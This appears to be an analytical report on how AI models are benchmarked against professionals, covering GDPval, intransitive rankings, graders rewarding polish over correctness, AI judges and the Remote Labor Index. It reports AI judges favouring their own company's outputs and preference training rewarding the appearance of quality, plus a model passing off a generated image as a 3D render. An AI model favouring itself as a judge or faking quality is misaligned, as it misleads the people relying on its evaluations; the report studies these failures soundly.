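The simplest alternative is to ask graders for a separate verdict on each criterion. In the table of three deliverables, accuracy, completeness and presentation each give a clear ranking, and the cycle appears only when the grader combines them. With separate ratings, a hospital could give more weight to accuracy and an advertising agency to presentation. However, picking a single winner would still require choosing the weights.

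Statistical models can also allow for cycles directly. Chawla and colleagues' mixture model fits several rankings and estimates how often each applies. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) keeps one rating per item but adds a term for particular match-ups, so A can have an advantage over B that their ratings don't explain. Both approaches need more data than a single scale does because they have more parameters to estimate.

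Voting rules can also produce a ranking. The Borda count orders models by their average win rate against all the others. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, it gives the same order as Bradley-Terry and is just as sensitive to an extra copy of C. The ranked pairs rule starts with the largest majority and works down, skipping any result that would complete a cycle. If A beats B 67% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 52%, the rule skips the last result and ranks them A, B, C. An extra copy of C would not change the order of A and B under this rule.

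*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposes game-theoretic averaging, which treats the comparisons as a game in which two players each choose a model and the player whose model the graders prefer wins. The method finds a mix of models that no single model can beat more than half the time, then rates each model against that mix. In the pool with two copies of C, the mix gives a third of the weight to A, a third to B and a sixth to each copy of C. All four models score 50%, so the extra copy no longer helps B. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), Nash learning from human feedback applies a similar idea to training.

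This approach has its own weakness. If one model beats all the others, the mix consists of that model alone, so every other rating depends on a single opponent. GDPval has the same limitation with its human baseline.

### How to test for cycles with expert graders

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, present a test for cycles in scored results, such as the winning margins in basketball games. The test fits one rating to each item, uses the ratings to predict the average result for each pair, and adds up the squared errors. A total larger than chance would produce is evidence of a cycle. Singh and Davidov found lasting cycles among teams in the National Basketball Association, and they discuss extending the method to plain wins and losses.

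The test needs enough different pairs. With K items and E pairs, it has E − (K − 1) independent checks. If GDPval compares ten models with the professionals but never with each other, there are 11 items and 10 pairs, which leaves no checks. Singh and Davidov prove that their test can't detect a cycle when the comparisons form a tree, as they do in this design.

None of the studies above had professionals compare finished work from their own field, so their cycle rates may not apply to GDPval. JudgmentBench, the legal study in which attorneys compared work at three levels of quality, is more similar to GDPval. Its data could be checked for cycles, although cycles would be less likely there than among the best AI models because the work was deliberately made to differ in quality.

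OpenAI could answer this directly by having its experts compare two models with each other on the same tasks. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Bradley-Terry predicts a 73% win rate from their scores against the professionals, while strong transitivity alone allows anything from 50% to 85%. Three verdicts on each of the 220 tasks would give a margin of error of about 3 to 6 points, which is small enough to detect a large departure from a single scale, but probably not one as small as the 4-point discrepancy that Xu and colleagues found.

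For some tasks, the same expert should judge all three pairs, several weeks apart. If individual experts' preferences form a cycle, asking them to judge accuracy, completeness and presentation separately could show which criterion decides each comparison. If each expert is consistent but the combined results form a cycle, the cause is a difference between experts or between tasks, and results for each group would be more useful than one overall rating.

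## Do graders reward polish more than correctness?

Polish means features of presentation, such as layout, length, fluency and confident tone, that can vary while correctness stays the same. Graders clearly respond to polish, but hardly anyone has directly tested whether professionals let it outweigh correctness. A polished file can also beat a correct one simply because graders see the layout of every page but overlook some of the mistakes.

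### Evidence from GDPval

In the 2025 GDPval results, Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for aesthetics, such as document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 for accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. Opus still had the higher win-or-tie rate, 47.6% compared with GPT-5's 38.8%. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' reasons for preferring the human's work and found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Opus, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they had not fully followed the instructions.

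Rates also varied by file type. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) gives these figures from a chart in the paper:

| File type | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% | 22% |
| PDF | 46% | not given |
| Excel | 45% | 36% |
| PowerPoint | 48% | not given |
| Other | 50% | 49% |

The article calls these figures win rates but doesn't say whether they include ties. They probably count only outright wins, because they seem too low to give Opus 47.6% overall if ties were included.

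The Decoder suggests that good layout gives a model an advantage with graders, and that the model loses this advantage in plain text, where graders judge its writing and reasoning instead. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work than other tasks. Those plain-text tasks may be harder for AI, or more of them may end in ties.

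Both models did the same tasks, however, so harder tasks alone can't explain why GPT-5 led on plain text and Opus on every other file type. The reversal is weak evidence that Opus gained from its formatting. PDFs, Excel files and the "other" category make up over 80% of deliverables, so at most a few dozen tasks were plain text. An 8-point gap on so few tasks could be chance.

Patwardhan and colleagues also tried to fix GPT-5's formatting. More than half of its PDFs had contained black squares, probably where an unusual character failed to display. They prompted the model to avoid such characters, convert every page to an image, look for cut-off or overlapping text, and repeat the checks after each repair. The model then looked at its own pages in 97% of cases, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.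 GPT-5's win rate against the professionals rose by 5 percentage points.

Better formatting may not account for the whole gain. In the prompt, the researchers also told GPT-5 to check its files against the request. In the same experiment, they let the model fetch material from the internet and had a GPT-5 judge pick the best of four attempts. Any of these changes could have improved the content.

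If none of the changes did harm, the formatting repairs added at most about 5 points, less than the 9-point gap between GPT-5 and Opus. Further repairs might have added more, since nearly two-thirds of the PowerPoint files still had serious errors.

### How style weakens blinding

Style can also affect a verdict by revealing who made the file. GDPval's blinding was only partial because graders could have recognized habits such as Claude's first-person phrasing.

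A medical study gives an idea of how much style reveals about whether AI or a doctor wrote a reply. *Automating Responses to Patient Portal Messages Using Generative AI* (Kaur, Budko and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5's replies to patients with doctors' replies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that 49 health professionals judged ten replies of each kind, and correctly identified 73% of the AI replies but only 50% of the doctors'.

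The health professionals mistook half of the doctors' replies for AI, and when they thought a reply came from AI, they were right about 59% of the time, only a little better than guessing. GDPval's deliverables are longer and contain more clues about who made them, so its graders may do better. OpenAI could ask each grader to guess the author after giving a verdict, then check whether the preference rate depends on the guess.

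### Experiments on tone and length

A direct test of polish would change how a piece of work is presented without changing its content. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) came close to this with crowdworkers. The researchers told several language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid that instruction from the people judging the answers. One group rated overall quality and another marked errors. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error.

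The crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the answer sounded assertive. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. However, the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so the comparison didn't hold content fully constant.

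Those graders were not specialists, and the models are long out of date. Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance* tested both expert annotators and crowdworkers on deliberately flawed answers and found a "concerning bias" in how graders treated factual errors.

JudgmentBench, the legal study described earlier, comes closer to professional grading. Its attorneys chose the version written to be better in 66.9% of comparisons, but the better versions also tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues therefore rewrote the weaker documents to reverse which version in each pair was longer, and returning attorneys judged 300 such pairs. About 66% of the attorneys' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share applies to all the comparisons, attorneys would choose the better version only about 56% of the time when both are the same length.

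This estimate assumes that the better document gains as much from being longer as it loses from being shorter. Yang and colleagues also stress that length may be part of quality, since a lawyer needs space to cover exceptions and competing arguments. The median comparison took under two minutes, which leaves little time to look past length. GDPval's graders spend over an hour on each comparison, so they may rely on length less.

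Experts can also prefer AI answers when polish gives those answers little advantage. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 contracts professors answered students' questions and then judged 2,918 blind pairs of answers, with no ties allowed. The researchers gave the AI models a target length based on the professors' own answers and standardized the formatting. The professors preferred the AI answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to students' learning, compared with 12.1% of the professors' answers.

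Salinas and colleagues tried to predict the verdicts from surface features such as length, structure, confident tone and readability. Only length was significantly associated with winning more often, and more readable answers did worse. The AI models won more often than these features predicted, so a good part of their advantage probably came from content. But the human answers were a modest standard, because the researchers had asked the professors to write each one in about three minutes without doing research.

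### Do experts catch planted errors?

Other studies test whether experts notice mistakes in fluent AI writing. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had PhD-level specialists check claims in AI-written research reports. The specialists had proposed the research questions themselves, in fields where they had published. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and four out of five of those contained a planted error.

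The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They must have misjudged at least a quarter of the planted errors, and about half if they got every sound claim right. In later rounds, AI agents challenged existing labels with evidence, and the specialists decided who was right. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds, so they were much better at settling a specific dispute than at finding errors on their own.

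Doctors had similar trouble in a simulation by Biro and colleagues. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of them didn't adequately correct the errors.

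Experience makes experts less likely to be misled by wrong suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 46% of mammograms correctly, down from 82%. Inexperienced ones fell from 80% to 20%.

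None of these three studies varied polish, so they can't show that it caused the mistakes. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, fluent, assured language plausibly makes clinicians more likely to accept errors, but none of the studies in the review tested this directly. The same gap exists for GDPval, because none of the experiments here varied polish and correctness separately while having professionals compare long deliverables from their own field.

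### How a polished error can win

Graders can care far more about correctness than about polish and still choose the polished file, if they miss its error. Suppose those who notice the error always choose the correct file, while those who miss it choose the better-looking file 70% of the time. If a share d of graders notice the error, the polished but flawed file wins

(1 − d) × 70%

of its comparisons. It wins 35% if half the graders notice the error, but 52.5% if only a quarter do. In the second case the flawed file is the favorite, even though every grader who saw the error rejected it.

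The concierge's reservation guide from GDPval could be used to test this. The organizers would make four versions: polished and complete, polished with a step missing, plain and complete, and plain with a step missing. Comparing the two complete versions would measure the appeal of polish, and comparing the two polished ones would measure the penalty for the missing step. The most important comparison would be between the polished version with a missing step and the plain, complete one. The organizers could also ask graders whether they noticed the missing step, to distinguish those who overlooked it from those who knowingly chose polish.

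### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Without such experiments, researchers can try to remove the effect of style statistically. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, an analysis first published in August 2024, added style features to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_A − θ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

As before, θ is a model's latent quality on the log-odds scale. Each z is the difference between the two answers on one style feature, and γ is the weight the regression gives to that feature. The four features are length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Length is measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. According to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the length term starts from the relative difference:

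(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 40 and 20 tokens, where the formula gives 0.33, than between answers of 520 and 500, where it gives 0.02.

The regression estimates the qualities and the style weights together. It can do this because each model's answers vary in length, so the votes show how a model's chance of winning changes with length. With every z set to zero, the regression predicts how often A would beat B if their answers had the same style.

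Li and colleagues found that length mattered most. *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the same method for a different set of models, gives Chatbot Arena's length weight as 0.249. At that weight, an answer longer by one standard deviation of the length feature would beat an answer from an equally good model about 56% of the time.

With style controlled, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, and on hard prompts Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. The site has shown style-controlled rankings by default since May 2025. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) later extended the method to emojis and emotional tone.

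Adjusting for style can change a ranking substantially. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied Compar:IA, a similar website run by the French government. On July 27, 2026, turning on the site's style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

Zilinskas and colleagues analyzed about 127,000 votes, controlling for vocabulary, readability and sentence structure as well as formatting and length. These controls moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning.

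Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. With controls only for formatting, the same difference in bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of being preferred after a single exchange, but only 7% higher odds after several. People who had read more may have relied less on appearance. However, users chose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### When polish is part of the job

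Style control can remove too much. If a model writes longer, better organized answers because it knows more, the adjustment may treat some of its knowledge as style. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, using the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better.

If style control removed only bias, the adjusted ranking should agree more closely than the raw one with tests that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign of this. For 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. The correlation was 0.70 after controlling for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment.

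Controlling for formatting also gave a slightly lower correlation with the six other benchmarks in the analysis, though none of the differences was statistically clear. The benchmarks test different skills from those voters look for, so they can't show which ranking is right. But the results are evidence against the assumption that an adjusted ranking must be closer to true ability. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and say that only an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed could separate bias from quality.

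Graders have more reason to count polish in professional work than in chatbot answers. The request for the concierge's guide asked for professional branding, so a plain list of correct steps would not have met it. A nurse quoted in the GDPval paper said the tasks required attention to both "clinical accuracy and professional formatting". Formatting faults can also make a document unusable, for example if a black square hides a price or a dose. A grader who marks down an ugly or confusing deliverable may be judging it as a client would.

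However, a client can see that a slide is badly laid out and ask someone to fix it, but may never notice a wrong total in an attractive spreadsheet. Polish is also weaker evidence of care when AI produces it. A person who spends an afternoon formatting a report probably rereads it in the process, while a model can produce a handsome report in minutes whether or not the figures are right. Training on human preferences could further weaken the link between polish and correctness by rewarding the appearance of quality.

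An overall preference rate can therefore reasonably include polish. But it doesn't show how much of a model's score comes from polish, so an employer who cares mostly about accuracy can't adjust for it.

### Asking about polish and correctness separately

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* grades polish and correctness separately. It covers 91 tasks in four simulated business projects, each lasting several weeks, with thousands of input files. Models produce deliverables such as spreadsheets, presentations and memos.

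Graders assess each deliverable in three ways. With a rubric of pass-or-fail checks, they grade whether the model followed the instructions, found requirements hidden across the files, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. In two separate pairwise comparisons with another model's deliverable, they judge which has the more thorough and better-supported analysis and which is more professionally presented.

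Under this system, a model that produces beautiful slides but reaches the wrong conclusion can win on presentation and still fail the rubric check. But the headline score combines all three grades into one Elo rating. On the December 2026 leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 1811 points and Claude Fable 5.2 has 1781. The 30-point lead could come from better analysis, better presentation or more passed checks, so a buyer needs the separate results. Like GDPval-AA, AA-Briefcase compares models with each other, not with professionals.

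In the study of replies to patients, health professionals rated each quality separately. They scored GPT-3.5's replies higher than the doctors' for empathy and readability, but found no statistically significant difference in accuracy or relevance. If they had only chosen the better reply overall, GPT-3.5 might have won on style alone, and readers could have taken the result as evidence of better medical advice. With only 20 replies, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference in accuracy.

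Graders don't always judge correctness separately from other qualities. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some answers that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and contradictions in them, even though being paired with the wrong prompt doesn't make an answer false. A bad overall impression apparently affected their other judgments. A good impression from an attractive layout could similarly make graders overlook errors.

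Different experts should therefore judge preference and correctness. In GDPval, one expert could compare the deliverables as a client would, while another checked the facts and calculations against the reference files. The second expert could work from a copy without decorative formatting, as long as it kept every table, chart and figure that carried information. This would take more expert time, but OpenAI could limit the extra check to a random sample of deliverables.

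## Can an AI judge stand in for the experts?

An AI judge agrees with an expert almost as often as a second expert does, and costs far less. It can tell a strong model from a weak one, but it is much less reliable for ranking close competitors or showing that a model matches professionals. A judge that is biased toward one side repeats the same error across comparisons, so collecting more judgments doesn't correct it.

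### Why evaluators turned to AI judges

GDPval's design requires 1,980 expert verdicts per model, and each takes over an hour. GDPval-AA, the variant with AI judges, had at least 312 leaderboard entries in July 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru. Having experts grade all of them this way would take more than 600,000 hours, or about 300 years of full-time work. The leaderboard also changes quickly. Fourteen of the top 15 entries in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* date from September 2026 or later.

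RAND, a US research institute, says that expert grading is expensive and slow, which limits the evaluation of language models at scale. It also warns that existing AI judges suffer from bias, low robustness and poor agreement with experts, particularly in specialized scientific fields.

### OpenAI's automated grader

Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader, based on GPT-5, to compare deliverables the way GDPval's experts do. The grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Much of the agreement in both cases is due to chance. If random verdicts would agree about 51% of the time, as in the earlier example, the grader's agreement with an expert is only three-quarters as far above chance as a second expert's. In the simple error model without ties, an expert gives the wrong verdict in 18% of comparisons and the grader in about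 26%.

The grader agreed with experts less often about strong OpenAI models. Some decline is normal, since experts also agree with each other less about strong models. But the grader came closest to the experts' own level of agreement on other companies' models, so its lower agreement on OpenAI's models probably has another cause as well. Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models often favor their own responses.

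They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not judge them reliably. It has no internet access and can run only Python, which ruled out three software tasks in other languages. It also handles sounds other than speech poorly.

Another limitation is that the grader lacks some of the fonts the professionals used. Parts of their files may not look as intended, which could bias the results against them. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had the grader's software packages available when they made their files.

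### Why high agreement can hide a bias

Suppose a model and a professional are equally good, and two AI judges each give the wrong verdict in 26% of comparisons. The first judge's mistakes favor each side equally often, so the model scores 50%. The second judge's mistakes all favor the model, so the model scores 76%. Each judge agrees with an expert about 66% of the time if the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. The agreement rate therefore can't show which judge is biased.

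More verdicts don't help either. If a judge's bias shifts a score by b points, and each independent verdict has a standard deviation of σ, the expected squared error after n verdicts is

b² + σ²/n

For a score near 50%, the standard deviation of a single verdict (σ) is about 50 points. With a bias of 3 points, the typical error is 4.5 points after 220 verdicts, 3.2 after 1,980 and 3.0 after 20,000. An ordinary confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, so with more verdicts it narrows around a score that is still biased.

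An AI judge that favors all AI models equally could still rank them correctly, but it would overstate how well they all do against professionals. If it favors one company's models, it also distorts the ranking.

### How GDPval-AA works

Artificial Analysis runs each model once on each of GDPval's 220 public tasks. Its software, Stirrup, gives the model a sandboxed computer containing the reference files and tools for running code, searching the web and viewing images. The model has up to 250 turns, each a message and its tool calls. It then submits its files or abandons the task.

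For each comparison, the system takes two models' submissions for the same task and labels them A and B at random. It then picks one of three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5), except that tasks with audio or video always go to Gemini. The judge receives the request, the reference files and both submissions, with documents converted to text and images, and decides which submission responds better to the request. Although Artificial Analysis calls the judges a panel, each verdict comes from a single model.

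Early matches spread each model evenly across tasks, judges and opponents. Later matches mostly pair models with similar ratings, because those results are hardest to predict and so add the most information.

Artificial Analysis fits the ratings with Crowd-BT, a version of the Bradley-Terry model for unreliable judges. In its standard form, if A would beat B with probability p under Bradley-Terry, the judge picks A with probability

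ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)

Here η is the chance that the judge reports the right verdict instead of reversing it. Artificial Analysis estimates η from past verdicts. The formula is the same as the earlier one for grader error, with e = 1 − η. It corrects for random mistakes but has no term for a judge that favors one company's models.

The scale also needs a fixed point, which has changed between versions. In *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1*, Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1000, confirming a figure previously sourced to a wiki page. The first version used Gemini 3 Pro as its judge, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*.

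| Version | Judge | Turn limit | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | probably GPT-5 (medium) at 1000 |
| v2, June 2026 | one of three, in rotation | 250 | human performance at 1000 |
| v2.1 | one of three, sampled for each match | 250 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 |

### What a rating says about human experts

At the launch of v2, Claude Fable 5 had 1818 points. With human performance at 1000, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that professionals would win one in 112 comparisons with it. GPT-5.5's v2 rating implies a higher win rate against professionals than OpenAI reported.

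Artificial Analysis did not explain in the announcement how it measured human performance. If the AI judges compared the professionals' files with the models' files, a rating above 1000 means only that these judges would usually prefer the model's work, and human experts might not.

A v2.1 rating has no human reference point. Claude Opus 5.5's rating of 1866 implies only that it would beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about 82% of the time if the judges made no random errors.

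The ratings can still be checked against OpenAI's results. The table uses the original GDPval-AA scale, as systems-analysis.ru recorded it in July 2026:

| Model | Win-or-tie rate against professionals, from OpenAI | GDPval-AA rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 348 |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1294 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 1753 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 1674 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 1769 |

Both measures put GPT-4o far below GPT-5, and GPT-5 far below the 2026 models. But they rank the closer pair, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, differently. OpenAI's results put GPT-5.4 slightly ahead, while GDPval-AA puts Opus 79 points ahead. Biased judges could explain this difference, but so could chance or the different tools the models had.

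The gaps also differ in size. GPT-5 is about 260 Elo points above GPT-4o by OpenAI's rates, but 946 points above it on GDPval-AA. More consistent judges would spread the models further apart, even if they were no more accurate than the experts. GPT-4o may also have struggled with Stirrup.

### Ethan Mollick's criticism

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies AI, has criticized GDPval-AA since at least April 2026. His posts on X were available for this report only through second-hand reports, some of which were written by AI. *Ethan Mollick Criticizes GDPval-AA Benchmark as 'Not Good'* (gentic.news, 2026) quotes him as saying that having Gemini 3.1 judge other models on public questions "tells us nothing" and that the benchmark "needs to stop being reported".

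Artificial Analysis replaced the single judge with the panel in June. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reports that Mollick objected the same day that AI models were still the judges and that the source of the human rating was unclear.

The second objection is sound, since the announcement doesn't explain how the human baseline was measured. The first objection goes too far if Mollick meant it literally, because the ratings separate models that experts also rate far apart. Using public questions is a weakness because companies can train on them, but human graders would not solve that problem.

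Later changes addressed part of the criticism. In *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.2*, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to private test sets "to prevent gaming". GDPval-AA made up 20% of the company's main index in June, but the company dropped it in version 5.0, and it is now a separate leaderboard. The June announcement doesn't mention Mollick, and the company may have had other reasons for the changes.

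Blockchain.News' *LLM-as-Judge Under Fire* (2026) recounts a February post in which Mollick raised a broader problem, citing research that found weaker judges can't reliably evaluate stronger models. Claude Opus 5, one of the three GDPval-AA judges, ranks only 15th as a contestant on the current leaderboard at its highest setting. Comparing two finished spreadsheets may be easier than making one, but a judge that would make a certain mistake may miss it in the work it is judging.

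### Does a panel remove self-preference?

When a judge picks its own answer, that answer may really be better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tries to separate quality from bias by comparing answers with those of several reference models, without using human graders. Several leading models were good at telling answers apart but still showed pronounced self-preference, so choosing a more capable judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

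Hiding who made each file removes one source of bias. The title of *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) indicates that labeling an answer as the judge's own or another model's can bias the verdict in either direction. GDPval-AA uses neutral labels, but a judge may still respond to a familiar style.

A panel of judges reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. Suppose each judge raises the win rate of its own company's models by 9 percentage points. When an Anthropic model is compared with an OpenAI model, Claude's bias and GPT's bias cancel out on average. Moonshot has no judge on the panel, so when an Anthropic model is compared with a Moonshot model, only Claude's bias affects the result. Claude judges a third of the matches, so the Anthropic model gains 3 percentage points. Between evenly matched models, that is worth about 21 Elo points, which is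 more than Opus 5.5's 10-point lead over Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Those numbers illustrate the arithmetic and don't show that the leaderboard is biased. Artificial Analysis reports "minimal bias" from its check for self-preference in Harvey LAB-AA, its test of legal work, but gives no figure. The judges in that test mark criteria pass or fail, which leaves less room for taste than choosing the better answer overall. A panel also can't cancel out a preference that all three judges share, such as one for AI models' writing style.

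### Order and the choice of judge

AI judges can also change their verdict when the same two answers appear in the opposite order. In a test of 27 models reported in Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter, even the best model did this 19.8% of the time.

This bias is easier to handle than self-preference because the people running the evaluation control the order. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) asks each judge in both orders and averages the probabilities. GDPval-AA instead assigns the labels at random, which stops the order from consistently helping one model but leaves extra noise in the individual verdicts.

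The verdict also depends on which model is the judge. *Joules-to-GDP*, a study of AI's economic value per unit of energy, used three small models to compare the same GLM 5.2 deliverables with professionals' work. Depending on the pair, two judges gave exactly the same verdict 72.3% to 77.2% of the time, or 72.8% to 79.2% when wins and ties were counted together.

In the same study, one judge graded two attempts by GLM 5.2 at each task, and its verdicts matched 77.7% of the time. Switching judges therefore changed the verdict about as often as giving the same judge a different attempt.

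The main judge also agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 71.9%. That is close to the 70.8% agreement between GDPval's experts, but with only 32 comparisons, the judge's true rate could be from about 55% to 84%.

### Using AI judges and experts together

An evaluator could have an AI judge grade every comparison and experts grade a random sample. The combined estimate would be

the experts' rate on the sample + λ × (the judge's rate on all comparisons − the judge's rate on the sample)

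The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the experts'. A constant bias in the judge appears in both of its rates and cancels out.

The savings are small, however, when the AI judge and the experts often disagree. If their verdicts have a correlation of ρ, using the judge can reduce the number of expert verdicts needed for a given precision by a fraction of at most ρ². For OpenAI's 2025 grader, ρ is roughly 0.30, so it would save at most about 9%. Even a judge that was always right would save only about 40%, because individual experts' verdicts are noisy.

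Checking a judge for bias toward a particular model also takes many expert verdicts. If the verdicts were independent and the judge agreed with experts as often as the 2025 grader did, measuring the difference between its score and theirs to within 5 points would take about 530 comparisons graded by both. OpenAI collected 1,980 expert verdicts per model for the original paper, so it could publish that difference for each model without hiring more experts.

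## Do models that match experts in preference also succeed on other measures?

Models that match experts in preference succeed on some other measures and fall far short on others. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its GDPval comparisons with professionals, but its work was acceptable on only 6.3% of projects in a test built from real freelance jobs. Claude Opus 5 got everything right on a set of accounting tasks with checkable answers, while licensed accountants averaged about 37%. The kind of work probably explains much of this spread, and the standard for success and the amount of context also matter. Nobody has measured how much grader bias contributes.

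### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can finish freelance jobs well enough for a paying client. The researchers bought samples of past work from freelancers and added some projects from other sources. The 240 projects include product designs, architectural plans, animations, games, audio and data analysis. Each consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The projects took professionals a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and cost an average of $633. The test leaves out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team.

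For each project, three evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with a professional's, knowing which is which, and the majority verdict decides. An evaluator can fail the AI's work because a reasonable client would not accept it, pass it because it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, or pass it and also rate it as better overall. The main score, the "automation rate", is the share of projects that pass. It is a kind of win-or-tie rate, with the extra condition that a client would accept the work.

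In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. GPT-5 had a rate of 1.7%. Evaluators found that 46% of the AI deliverables were poor in quality, 36% were incomplete, and 18% contained corrupted files. Some videos ran for 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. The few successes were mostly audio and image work, along with writing and data retrieval. Manus's successful projects were worth $1,720 in total, or about $290 each, less than half the average project price.

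Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each passed a random 2.5% of the work would agree about 95% of the time. The high agreement rate shows that evaluators rejected nearly everything, but it doesn't show that they agreed on which few projects deserved to pass. At such low pass rates, a handful of mistaken passes could double a score, which is presumably why the researchers audited every deliverable that evaluators had marked as a success.

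Scores have since risen quickly. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, or about 99 of the 240 projects. Claude Opus 5.5, which leads the GDPval-AA ranking, scored about 21%.

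Better models account for only part of the rise to 15.8%. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticized each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it costs more to run.

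The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge, after adjusting the judge's threshold to match human verdicts on four older agents. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, nearly three times the human rate, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the human rate. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the humans.

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows what such a judge can miss. The client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but an image generator had made it, and the 3D model that should have produced it was crude and untextured. A judge would have had to open the 3D file to notice the problem.

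### Why RLI scores are so much lower than GDPval's

Both tests compare an AI deliverable with a professional's and count ties in the AI's favor, yet the same models get very different scores:

| Model | GDPval win-or-tie rate | RLI automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% (Thinking version) | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

Each row compares results for the same generation of models, so the gap can't come from testing older models on RLI. The tools differed between the tests, and this affected scores. GPT-5 scored 1.7% on RLI when it worked through a command line and 0.8% when it operated a desktop. But GPT-5.5 reached only 6.3% even with the improved setup.

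The wording of RLI's standard doesn't explain the gap either, because in one respect it is more lenient than GDPval's. A deliverable that is slightly worse than the professional's but good enough for a client loses in GDPval. In RLI, it fits neither the failing nor the passing verdict exactly, so an evaluator could pass it. Most of GPT-5's losing deliverables in GDPval were still fit for use, so judging them by whether they were acceptable would probably have raised its score there, not cut it to 1.7%.

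The main remaining explanations are that RLI's projects are much harder for AI, or that its evaluators apply their standard much more strictly than GDPval's experts would.

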